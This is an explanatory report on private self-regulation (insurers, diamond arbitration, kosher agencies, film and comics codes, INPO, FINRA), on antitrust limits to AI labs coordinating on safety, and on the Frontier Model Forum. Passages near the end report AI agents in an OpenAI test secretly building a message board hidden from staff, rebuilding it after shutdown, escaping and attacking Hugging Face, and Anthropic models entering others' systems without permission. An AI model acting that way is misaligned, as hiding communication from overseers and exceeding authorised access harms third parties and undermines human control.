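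A person buying a lamp cannot tell whether its insulation will fail. A fire insurer pays for the damage when it does, and can learn from thousands of claims which equipment is dangerous. Pressure from insurers therefore took the place of a legislative threat. Governments later added to that pressure. Many local codes require approved electrical equipment, as do federal rules for some workplace equipment, and the courts protect the laboratory's label as a trademark. The laboratory's early years are good evidence that insurers can start such a system alone, but government support contributed to its later success.

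*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Lisa Bernstein, 1992) describes how members of the Diamond Dealers Club in New York policed one another. They traded valuable stones on credit and often sealed a deal with a handshake. Members had to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club could punish those who went to court instead. The arbitrators kept a case private as long as the loser paid. If he did not, the club announced his default to diamond exchanges around the world, and few dealers would trade with him again.

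The threat of exclusion from trade kept dealers in line, as the threat of legislation does in other industries. Exclusion was a severe penalty because many dealers belonged to close-knit Orthodox Jewish families and communities, and a bad reputation could outlast a career. The winner of an arbitration could still ask a New York judge to enforce the award, and judges would overturn one only on narrow grounds.

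Kosher certification is the hardest test because neither the buyer nor an insurer can detect a breach from its effects. Food made with the wrong gelatin looks and tastes the same and makes nobody ill. Timothy Lytton's *Kosher* (2013) describes widespread fraud in the American kosher meat trade early in the twentieth century, when supervisors often depended on the businesses they supervised. New York made kosher fraud a crime in 1915, but enforcement was too weak to stop it.

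Private agencies later built a much more reliable system. A food company pays an agency to inspect its ingredients and factories and to let it use the agency's symbol. Hundreds of agencies now compete, though a few large ones dominate. They depend on one another, because a biscuit certified by one agency may contain flavourings certified by several others. An agency that hears another is lax can refuse ingredients certified by that agency, and observant customers report suspicious products. Agencies compete on reliability, rather than undercutting one another's standards as supervisors had in the meat trade, mainly because some of their customers care intensely and share what they learn.

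Legislators could hardly have taken over kosher certification. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down New York's definition of kosher because it entangled the state with religion. But certification agencies still rely on courts to enforce their contracts and stop companies from using their symbols without permission.

### What replaces the threat

In each of these private systems, someone who suffers from a breach, or cares about it, can take their business elsewhere. Game shops could keep refusing to sell restricted games to children after the Supreme Court removed the threat of a law in 2011, partly because parents were their customers. But online advertisers' customers were businesses that wanted better-targeted advertisements, and the people they tracked paid them nothing. A newspaper's customers are its readers, but the victim of an intrusive story is usually someone else, and the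 intrusion may be why people buy the paper.

Losing the private body's approval must also cost a firm more than it expects to gain by cheating. Suppose a food company could save $50,000 a year by using a cheaper, non-kosher ingredient, but would lose $1 million in profit if it lost its certificate. Cheating is a losing bet if the chance of being caught in a given year is above 5 per cent. If the certificate is worth only $60,000, the chance has to be above 83 per cent. A valuable certificate can therefore make up for infrequent inspections. An online advertiser around 2002 would have lost almost nothing by leaving the NAI, so even perfect inspection would not have persuaded it to stay.

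Someone, not necessarily the buyer, must also be able to discover the breach. Shoppers cannot see faulty insulation or forbidden gelatin, but they can recognise a label and rely on an inspector who would lose business by being wrong. Visible harm is not enough to restrain an industry, however. Newspapers printed their intrusions for millions to read, and distillers dropped their own ban on broadcast advertising in 1996 although anyone could see the advertisements.

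These private systems were also picked with hindsight because they succeeded. The old kosher meat trade shows that demanding customers are not enough without trustworthy inspectors, and the diamond trade shows that a successful system may address only a narrow set of problems. Diamond dealers' arbitration protected them from one another for generations, but it did nothing about rebel armies that sold rough diamonds to pay for wars in Angola and Sierra Leone. Dealers in New York lost nothing by buying these diamonds, and customers could not tell where the stones in their rings came from. The industry began to act around 2000, under pressure from campaigners, the United Nations and legislators. The certification scheme that followed in 2003 relies on governments to certify exports of rough diamonds and turn away shipments without a certificate.

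## Do industry codes shut out competitors?

An industry code can shut out competitors if complying costs a small firm as much as a large one, or if established firms write the rules around products they already sell. American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, and in 2026 a dispute arose over how far it allows AI companies to cooperate on safety.

### The same audit for a large firm and a small one

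Suppose a code requires every member to pay for a yearly audit costing $20 million. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for a firm with revenue of $100 million, which is a larger share than many companies keep as profit. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, was about that size in 2025, with annual recurring revenue of $100 million, according to PYMNTS's *Startup Cohere Raises $500 Million for Its AI Model for Enterprises*.

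The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided it raises its rivals' costs by enough more. Suppose an audit costs every firm $20 million a year. That adds 20 cents per unit for a large firm that sells 100 million units a year, and a dollar per unit for each small rival that sells 20 million. If the rivals raise their prices by a dollar, and the large firm does the same without losing sales, it takes in an extra $100 million and gains $80 million after paying for the audit. Unlike a price war, which would lose the firm money at first, this tactic is profitable immediately, even if no rival goes out of business.

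The example assumes that the small firms' costs set the market price. If several large firms compete hard, the price may not rise. In that case, they gain only if the audit drives smaller firms out or discourages new ones.

A code can reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them or by charging members according to size, as the nuclear operators' institute does when it bases dues on sites and reactors. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a framework for federal regulation in June 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. A $20 million audit would cost a company just over the revenue threshold about 4 per cent of its yearly AI revenue.

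This answers much of the objection about fixed costs, though a start-up with a billion-dollar research budget and no sales would still have to comply. The costs could be far above $20 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, puts the company's contract with one outside evaluator, Accenture, at $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, twice Cohere's recurring revenue in 2025. A smaller developer would presumably need less evaluation, but it might struggle if it were expected to match the largest companies' spending.

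### Rules that fit existing products

Some rules exclude a firm because of what it sells, no matter how much it can spend. When comics publishers banned "horror" from titles, they eliminated EC's best-selling comics and left their own milder ones alone. An AI code might require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within hours. A company that runs its models on its own servers could comply easily, but a developer of open-weight models could not comply at all, because anyone can download and keep them. The rule might still be a good one, because being unable to withdraw a dangerous model is a risk. So a rule can exclude some firms without having been written for that purpose.

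In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland modelled markets in which buyers cannot judge quality in advance. He found that a minimum standard can help those buyers, but a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Suppose a town has ten electricians, two of them dangerous. A standard that excludes those two would protect customers. But if the other eight write the standard, the best six gain by excluding two competent colleagues as well, because six electricians can charge more than eight. Customers who would have been happy with cheaper, adequate work lose out.

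Many codes are too weak, but the same code can also be too strict, because firms resist rules that reduce their sales and welcome rules that limit competition. The cigarette code of 1964 left most advertising campaigns intact, yet for more than a year it stopped brands from competing on their tar figures.

### *The Outlaw* and the independent film-makers

In 1946, the film producer Howard Hughes sued Hollywood's trade association for restraining trade. His western *The Outlaw* had a Production Code certificate, but the association moved to withdraw it after he promoted the film with advertisements that the association had not approved. A federal judge in New York refused to stop the association, partly because Hughes's company had agreed to follow its rules. The association withdrew the certificate that September. Many large cinema chains then refused to show the film, but it drew big crowds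 at independent cinemas.

Hughes is a poor example of a helpless outsider, since he was rich and the quarrel gave the film free publicity. The judge's reasoning was hard on smaller producers. A producer who needed the studios' cinemas had little choice but to accept the association's rules, so agreeing to them did not show that he thought them fair.

Independent film-makers have made similar complaints about the age ratings that replaced the Code. In 1990 the distributor Miramax sued over the X rating for Pedro Almodóvar's *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!*. A New York judge left the rating in place but sharply criticised how the association rated films. The association replaced X with NC-17 a few months later.

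Trey Parker and Matt Stone, the creators of *South Park*, said in Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006) that raters gave them more help when they worked for a studio. When their independent comedy *Orgazmo* received an NC-17 in 1997, they said, the raters would not tell them what to cut. Two years later, they said, the raters sent detailed notes on the *South Park* film, made for Paramount, that helped them get an R. Two films are not enough to prove bias, but they suggest how a body can favour its members without unfair rules. In 2007 the association began letting film-makers cite other films when they appealed, which made unequal treatment easier to challenge.

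### Why a code has to exclude someone

If a code cannot exclude anyone, firms can break it, save the cost of complying, and lose nothing. Members also have a legitimate interest in how firms that never joined behave. An accident at a start-up's reactor outside the nuclear operators' institute, for instance, could hurt the operators too. An exclusion should be judged by whether the firm has done something the code reasonably forbids, and whether it could get back in by stopping.

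Common standards can also help newcomers. Suppose buyers cannot tell good products, worth $100 to them, from bad ones, worth $40. If half the products on sale are good, buyers will pay about $70 for an unknown brand. A newcomer whose good product costs $80 to make would lose money at that price, while a famous competitor can charge $100 on its reputation. If an independent certificate costs $10 per unit and convinces buyers, the newcomer can also charge $100 and make a profit of $10 per unit. Underwriters Laboratories' label works this way for a little-known lamp maker.

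But the certificate helps only newcomers that sell enough units to spread the cost of the test. A $1 million test adds $10 per unit for a company that sells 100,000 units and $100 per unit for one that sells 10,000, enough to keep the smaller company out of the market.

### What American antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Firms and customers who win an antitrust suit can usually recover three times their losses.

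A good cause does not make a boycott by competitors legal. In the 1930s, makers of original dress designs formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to fight cheap copies, which neither copyright nor patent law stopped. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies, and the guild sent people into shops to check. About 12,000 retailers signed up, many of them under pressure. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if copying was wrong. It called the guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and courts. The film studios' agreement to keep uncertified films out of their cinemas looked much like the guild's boycott. A shop that decides on its own to stock only rated video games faces less legal risk.

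In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member, without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted that the exchange's power under federal law to police its members' dealings might justify excluding someone, but held that the exchange could not exclude him without giving him a chance to respond. In 1985 the Court clarified that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an exclusion illegal. The legal risk of excluding someone is greatest when the group controls something competitors need.

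*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about who writes the standard. A private fire-safety association publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it was due to vote on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Steel-conduit makers, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 to 390. A plastic-conduit maker sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, before tripling under antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It approved of private safety standards based on expert judgement but objected to companies with a financial interest packing the meeting.

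Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation. The Constitution protects firms that lobby legislators, even for a law that would ruin their competitors, but the Court refused to extend that protection to Allied Tube's packing of a private vote. AI companies therefore take less antitrust risk by asking Congress for a strict rule than by imposing the same rule themselves.

### Anthropic's request and the charge of "moat-digging"

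On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most capable models. He was responding partly to an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The law firm Holland & Knight points out that Amodei's first proposal, letting outside evaluators work inside each company, needs no agreement between competitors. His second proposal would require them to agree, for example, that a model able to break into software on its own must pass certain safety tests before anyone develops it further. They might also agree to limit the computing power they use for training. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as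 quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected the next day. He called the request Silicon Valley incumbents' latest attempt to shape regulation, and said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" could not write the rules behind a waiver. He told an investment summit in Toronto that the risks were real but that the solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Other critics called the plan a cartel.

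Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was equally suspicious. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said on 15 September, according to an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq. He meant that regulation would keep new companies out while the exemption let established ones stop competing. He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion.

Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson told an audience in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that a competitive model seemed to be getting cheaper to build. If he was right, the leading companies have more to fear from newcomers and more to gain from a barrier to entry. But Anthropic's proposed thresholds would spare most small developers, which weakens the charge that its regulatory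 plan would shut out competitors. The thresholds don't answer the charge against an exemption, since a few large companies could still agree to compete less. Cohere competes with these companies and has its own reasons to oppose them.

The labs disagreed about what they needed. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. By October, though, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

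### Sharing a warning and agreeing to slow down

Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because antitrust law treats safety talks and slowdown agreements differently. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack, with little antitrust risk. A lab that warns competitors about a way to defeat a model's safeguards is sharing similar information. It reveals nothing about its prices, customers or plans, and each company can still decide for itself how to respond.

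The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see a joint slowdown by AI labs as an agreement to restrict output, which is automatically illegal if it has no other purpose. Citing safety as the purpose may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

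The table applies these principles to four things AI companies might do together. The outcomes are only likely, since they would depend heavily on the details.

| Joint action | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks and model vulnerabilities | Low risk if they leave out commercial plans |
| Fund safety research but set their own release dates | Rule of reason, with a good case for approval |
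| Adopt a common safety test that cloud providers require | Rule of reason, with more risk if outsiders cannot take the test on fair terms |
| Agree to limit training or delay new models | High risk, and possibly automatic illegality |

Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be wary of agreements between competitors to delay products. If two labs agree to delay their new models by six months, they may reduce the risk of an accident, but they also save money on research while customers wait. An outsider cannot easily tell which benefit motivated them. Each lab may lawfully slow down alone, but it then risks losing customers to labs that don't. Government could remove that risk by imposing the same pace on every lab, which would make a private agreement unnecessary.

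### Bills, guidance and a lawsuit

Congress had taken up the issue before Amodei's essay. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). On 23 July, Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate Senate bill on sharing information about the risks of frontier models (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing*, 2026). A House bill on the same subject was introduced the same day (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026). Each bill went to its chamber's judiciary committee.

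*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed by Ohio congressman Latta, would have gone further. One clause would have protected companies that exchange information or help about AI security risks in good faith. The next would have protected them when they coordinated strategies to reduce those risks through delay. The first clause has a close precedent in a 2015 law, in which Congress exempted the sharing of cyber-threat information from antitrust law, a year after the agencies had said such sharing was mostly lawful anyway.

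The Justice Department preferred to work within existing law. Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, thought the law already allowed some cooperation on safety, and promised a meeting to any lab with a concern. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can already ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, agreed that legitimate safety work needed no exemption.

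The labs have reason to want more certainty. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the agencies asked in 2026 for comments on a replacement but had not issued one at the time of writing. Woodward's assurances may also not hold once he is no longer in charge, since President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*.

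The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). In mid-November most still thought guidance would be useful but opposed an exemption. One expert warned that industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

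However, guidance does not stop private lawsuits. In September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and left customers with less for their money, according to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*. As evidence they cited public replies to Amodei's essay, including Elon Musk's "Dario is right", and a July statement by senior AI employees about how competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

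The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so they will have to show that the four companies made an agreement. Publicly endorsing a competitor's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the essay asks for the government's permission first. A signed pact to delay new models would be much stronger evidence, and a letter from the Justice Department would not stop customers from suing over the pact.

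## How does the Frontier Model Forum compare with these bodies?

Six large American companies cooperate on AI safety through the Frontier Model Forum, which shares warnings, funds research and publishes guidance. The Forum does not inspect or rate its members, and its published terms give it no power to fine or expel them. It is a weaker enforcer than the nuclear, film, comics, video-game and internet bodies, though its founders set it up for a different purpose.

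### Five days after the White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, protect the models from theft and report publicly on the models' capabilities. The commitments carried no penalties and mostly applied to models more powerful than those already on the market. They were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The Biden administration said it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation.

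The companies also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, thought it might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum has the tax status of a trade association, which allows it to lobby, but according to its *Our mission* it does not.

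The threat behind the Forum was vaguer than the one American video-game makers faced, because no bill specified what the companies had to do to satisfy legislators, or by when. The threat also faded. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Online advertisers left their self-regulatory body after a similar change, but the Forum kept its members.

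Staying in the Frontier Model Forum cost its members little. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. The second-year figure is $500,000 for each of its six members. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, has a budget of about $5 million per member.

INPO's board consists of chief executives, who can order changes at their own plants. In late 2025 the Forum's board had one representative from each member, most of whom worked in policy or external affairs. The Forum promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds in its founding announcement, *Our purpose*, but its more recent description of its governance lists only an executive director, Chris Meserole, and the board of company representatives.

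### Who is outside

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. No Chinese lab belongs, nor do Cohere, the French developer Mistral or Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2026 TechCentral called xAI the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, which is true only if you leave out Chinese labs.

More companies would qualify under the Forum's definition of a frontier model than have joined. A model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. One released in June 2026 therefore had to beat only those widely deployed by June 2025, even if competitors had released better ones since. DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese labs that TechCentral describes as closing in on the frontier, might already qualify on capability alone.

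Politics makes their membership unlikely. In June 2026 Meserole told a House subcommittee that foreign rivals could copy American models' abilities without their safeguards by training on the models' outputs. His written evidence notes that DeepSeek has been accused of doing this (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A body that treats some Chinese developers as a threat will find it hard to exchange secrets with them. Yet a serious accident at DeepSeek or xAI could damage the reputations of all six members, which have no way to inspect either company.

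### What the Forum has produced

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 briefs and five technical reports issued by 31 July 2026, on topics such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. One brief describes an emerging consensus on when a model's knowledge of biology calls for further tests or stronger safeguards. Another sorts biological safety test results into those that companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts and those they should keep private.

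This guidance is more specific than an instruction to act "responsibly", and a company new to the subject could learn a lot from it. But members do not have to follow it. The reports also draw heavily on what members already do, so they are more likely to spread existing practices than to recommend anything most members would find expensive.

The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with about $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so the fund's work has value beyond the Forum's members. The Meridian Institute, an outside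 organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so a body run by AI companies now manages money for testing their models.

The Forum's most distinctive achievement is an agreement on sharing information, which all six members had signed by March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information it covers:

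- weaknesses in models, including "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at acting without human direction

Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures that an outsider could check.

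The companies signed this agreement two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so fear of federal law does not easily explain it. European rules were still on the way, but the companies also had a direct interest in one another's warnings. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and telling a competitor about it does the company almost no harm. A company has much less reason to share its own embarrassing failures, and the agreement is voluntary.

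### What members have to do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires an applicant to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and to publish its guidelines for dealing with them. The applicant must also provide evidence that it supports outside evaluations and that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, though it need not ever have delayed one. After joining, it must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

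These conditions could keep out a company with no safety programme. But the published terms include no later inspection of whether members still meet them, and no penalty for those that do not. The Forum may be able to end a membership under its internal rules, as most associations can, but it has published no grounds or procedure for doing so.

Expulsion from the Forum would have little effect, because no cloud provider, insurer or large customer is known to require membership. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all members, could start to require it, because they rent out much of the computing power that smaller developers need, just as the Hollywood studios owned the cinemas that independent producers needed. But if the three agreed to refuse non-members, they would risk the same antitrust liability as the dress designers who boycotted shops selling copies. The refusal would also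 do limited harm to xAI, which has large data centres of its own.

The table compares the Forum with five earlier bodies on the six features set out at the start.

| Body | Threat | Coverage | Rules | Inspection | What a violator loses | Link to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The White House was preparing an order and wanted a law. | Six American companies belong, but not xAI or any Chinese lab. | It publishes detailed guidance that members may ignore. | Nobody inspects members for it. | Its published terms include no penalty. | It advises government agencies, but none supervises it. |
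| INPO (nuclear) | A second accident might have closed every plant. | Every American operator belongs. | Written objectives cover 15 areas of a plant's work. | Teams of 18 to 25 experts visit each station. | A poor score can raise a plant's insurance premiums. | The nuclear regulator accepts its training accreditation. |
| Production Code Administration (film) | Congress considered censorship during a Catholic boycott. | It claimed every major company and 99 per cent of the others. | The Code banned particular subjects, words and scenes. | Staff read scripts and watched finished films. | A film without a certificate lost the best cinemas. | It had no legal powers, but it anticipated state censors' cuts. |
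| Comics Code Authority | States and cities were banning comics. | Most publishers joined, but Dell, the largest, did not. | Its 41 rules banned vampires and werewolves, among other things. | Reviewers checked artwork before printing. | Wholesalers refused most comics without the seal. | No agency supervised it, though senators watched it. |
| ESRB (video games) | A Senate bill would have created a federal commission. | Console makers require every game to have a rating. | Publishers must disclose content that affects a rating. | Raters watch footage supplied by the publisher. | Most large shops refuse unrated games. | The FTC tested whether shops enforced its ratings. |
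| IWF (internet) | Police threatened to prosecute providers. | Blocking covered over 98 per cent of home connections by 2009. | It applies British criminal law on child abuse images. | Analysts assess reports and search for images. | A host that ignores a notice risks prosecution. | Police and ministers helped to create it. |

The Forum's coverage is respectable, and its guidance is more detailed than many industry codes. It differs most from the other bodies on inspection and penalties. The Forum issues no verdict on any model, while even the ESRB, which sees only what publishers submit, gives each game a rating that affects where the publisher can sell it.

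### The agent incidents of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face tested how the industry handles a serious failure. In May 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test began leaving one another messages in an internal software repository. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message*, OpenAI's staff did not notice the messages for about two months. They shut the message board down on 4 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, and thought they had solved the problem. The agents rebuilt it within days and then broke into Hugging Face.

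Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' involvement on 21 July. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to verify what the agents had done, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study why. METR's investigation and OpenAI's own report gave the public a detailed account in August, as Shivam describes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

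The Forum has no known public role in any of this. As of 10 September, its publications list included nothing on the attack, and the newest item was a 31 July brief about AI agents and biological tools. Members may have warned each other privately through the Forum, but the sharing agreement is confidential, so the public wouldn't necessarily know.

The Forum's absence from the response fits its own plans. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which the Forum published two months before the attack, distinguishes between sharing lessons, reporting an incident to the authorities and containing it, and leaves containment mainly to the company affected. It also argues that voluntary sharing is generally the best way to deal with near-misses and early signs of trouble. The message board that OpenAI found on 4 July was such a sign, so the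 fairer test is whether OpenAI told the other members about it before the agents reached Hugging Face. Outsiders do not know whether it did, and the agreement did not require it to. Hugging Face was not a member, so the Forum's channel was not set up to warn it.

A stricter rule might not have protected Hugging Face either. INPO's deadline of six working days for urgent reports, counted from 4 July, would have passed on 13 July, only three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI also could not have reported in May what it had not yet noticed. Outside inspectors might have found the messages earlier, though two sets of outside inspectors missed years of corrosion at Davis-Besse.

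Mandatory reporting would have been more useful to other labs. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Counting OpenAI, half the Forum's members have had similar failures. INPO would have warned every member after the first case and later checked how they responded. OpenAI plans to strengthen its network protections, monitoring and incident response, according to its technical report on the attack, but the Forum has no published procedure for checking that it does so.

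### A young body with a narrower job

The Forum can fairly reply that it was not set up to police AI companies. Its three stated purposes are to identify good practice and support standards, to advance research, and to help people share information. Enforcement might even interfere with information sharing. The Forum argued in its May brief that companies will share less if they fear that a regulator will punish them or a competitor will benefit. Meserole also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels because that would be faster than building new institutions.

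INPO does both jobs by keeping its scores secret, and an AI body that scored its members would have to decide whether to do the same.

INPO also needed years to gain its authority. The insurer demanded Philadelphia Electric's reports five years after INPO was founded, and the federal training rule came nine years after that. The Forum turned three in July 2026, so it would be unreasonable to expect the same influence already.

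INPO began evaluating plants in 1980 and spent the following years getting chief executives, insurers and the regulator to act on what its inspectors found. The Forum has no such findings, and more time will not produce them unless its members agree to let inspectors in. It is most likely to gain authority through the standards it helps develop. If large customers or regulators began to require a standard based on its guidance, companies would have to follow it whether or not they belonged to the Forum, much as the American toy industry's voluntary safety standard eventually became law.

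Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a new standards authority, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They seem to want a separate body for the stricter work.

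## Could a new self-regulatory body bind AI labs?

A new self-regulatory body could bind AI labs if a law made them join it and a government agency backed its decisions. American stockbrokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and AI executives took it as their model in 2026. But the version that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning that September had no government agency behind it.

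### How FINRA binds stockbrokers

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, after the crash of 1929. The SEC could supervise a few stock exchanges, but thousands of dealers traded outside them. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers regulate themselves through associations registered with the SEC, and the next year they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers.

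Dealers could legally stay out of the association, but doing so was expensive because the Act let members refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Congress had in effect authorised a boycott that antitrust law might otherwise have forbidden. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities with the public. The association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm in 2007 and became FINRA.

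FINRA writes its own rules, but most need the SEC's approval after public comment, and the SEC can change them itself. FINRA examines risky firms every year and the rest at least every four years. Firms and their employees must hand over records and answer questions. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion puts most brokers out of business. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood, a share-trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in compensation, partly for giving them misleading information.

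The Constitution may also require the SEC to oversee FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not expel a firm without government review. If Congress let an AI body shut labs out of the market, it would probably need a government agency to oversee that body too.

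### What FINRA and its predecessor missed

In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, studied public prices on Nasdaq, the stock market that the dealers' association then owned. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but the economists found that for many large companies they almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares therefore paid at least $125 more than if the gap had been an eighth. In 1996 the SEC, a government agency, censured the association for failing to police its dealers and made it agree to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

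FINRA also missed two of the largest frauds in American history, those of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. Madoff, a former Nasdaq chairman, owned a brokerage that belonged to FINRA. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed warning signs at his firm, though FINRA had no authority over the investment-advice business where he ran the fraud. The review also found that at least five sources had given credible warnings about Stanford's bogus certificates of deposit between 2003 and 2005. The SEC failed to stop either man for years, so having two supervisors did not guarantee that one would act.

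Individual misconduct is easier to measure because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to study American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct found new ones in the industry within a year. These figures suggest that FINRA lets too many offenders keep working, but they don't show how much misconduct it prevents, because there is no similar American market without FINRA for comparison.

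### Hassabis's plan and Amodei's alternative

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI modelled on FINRA. It would test the most capable models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day.

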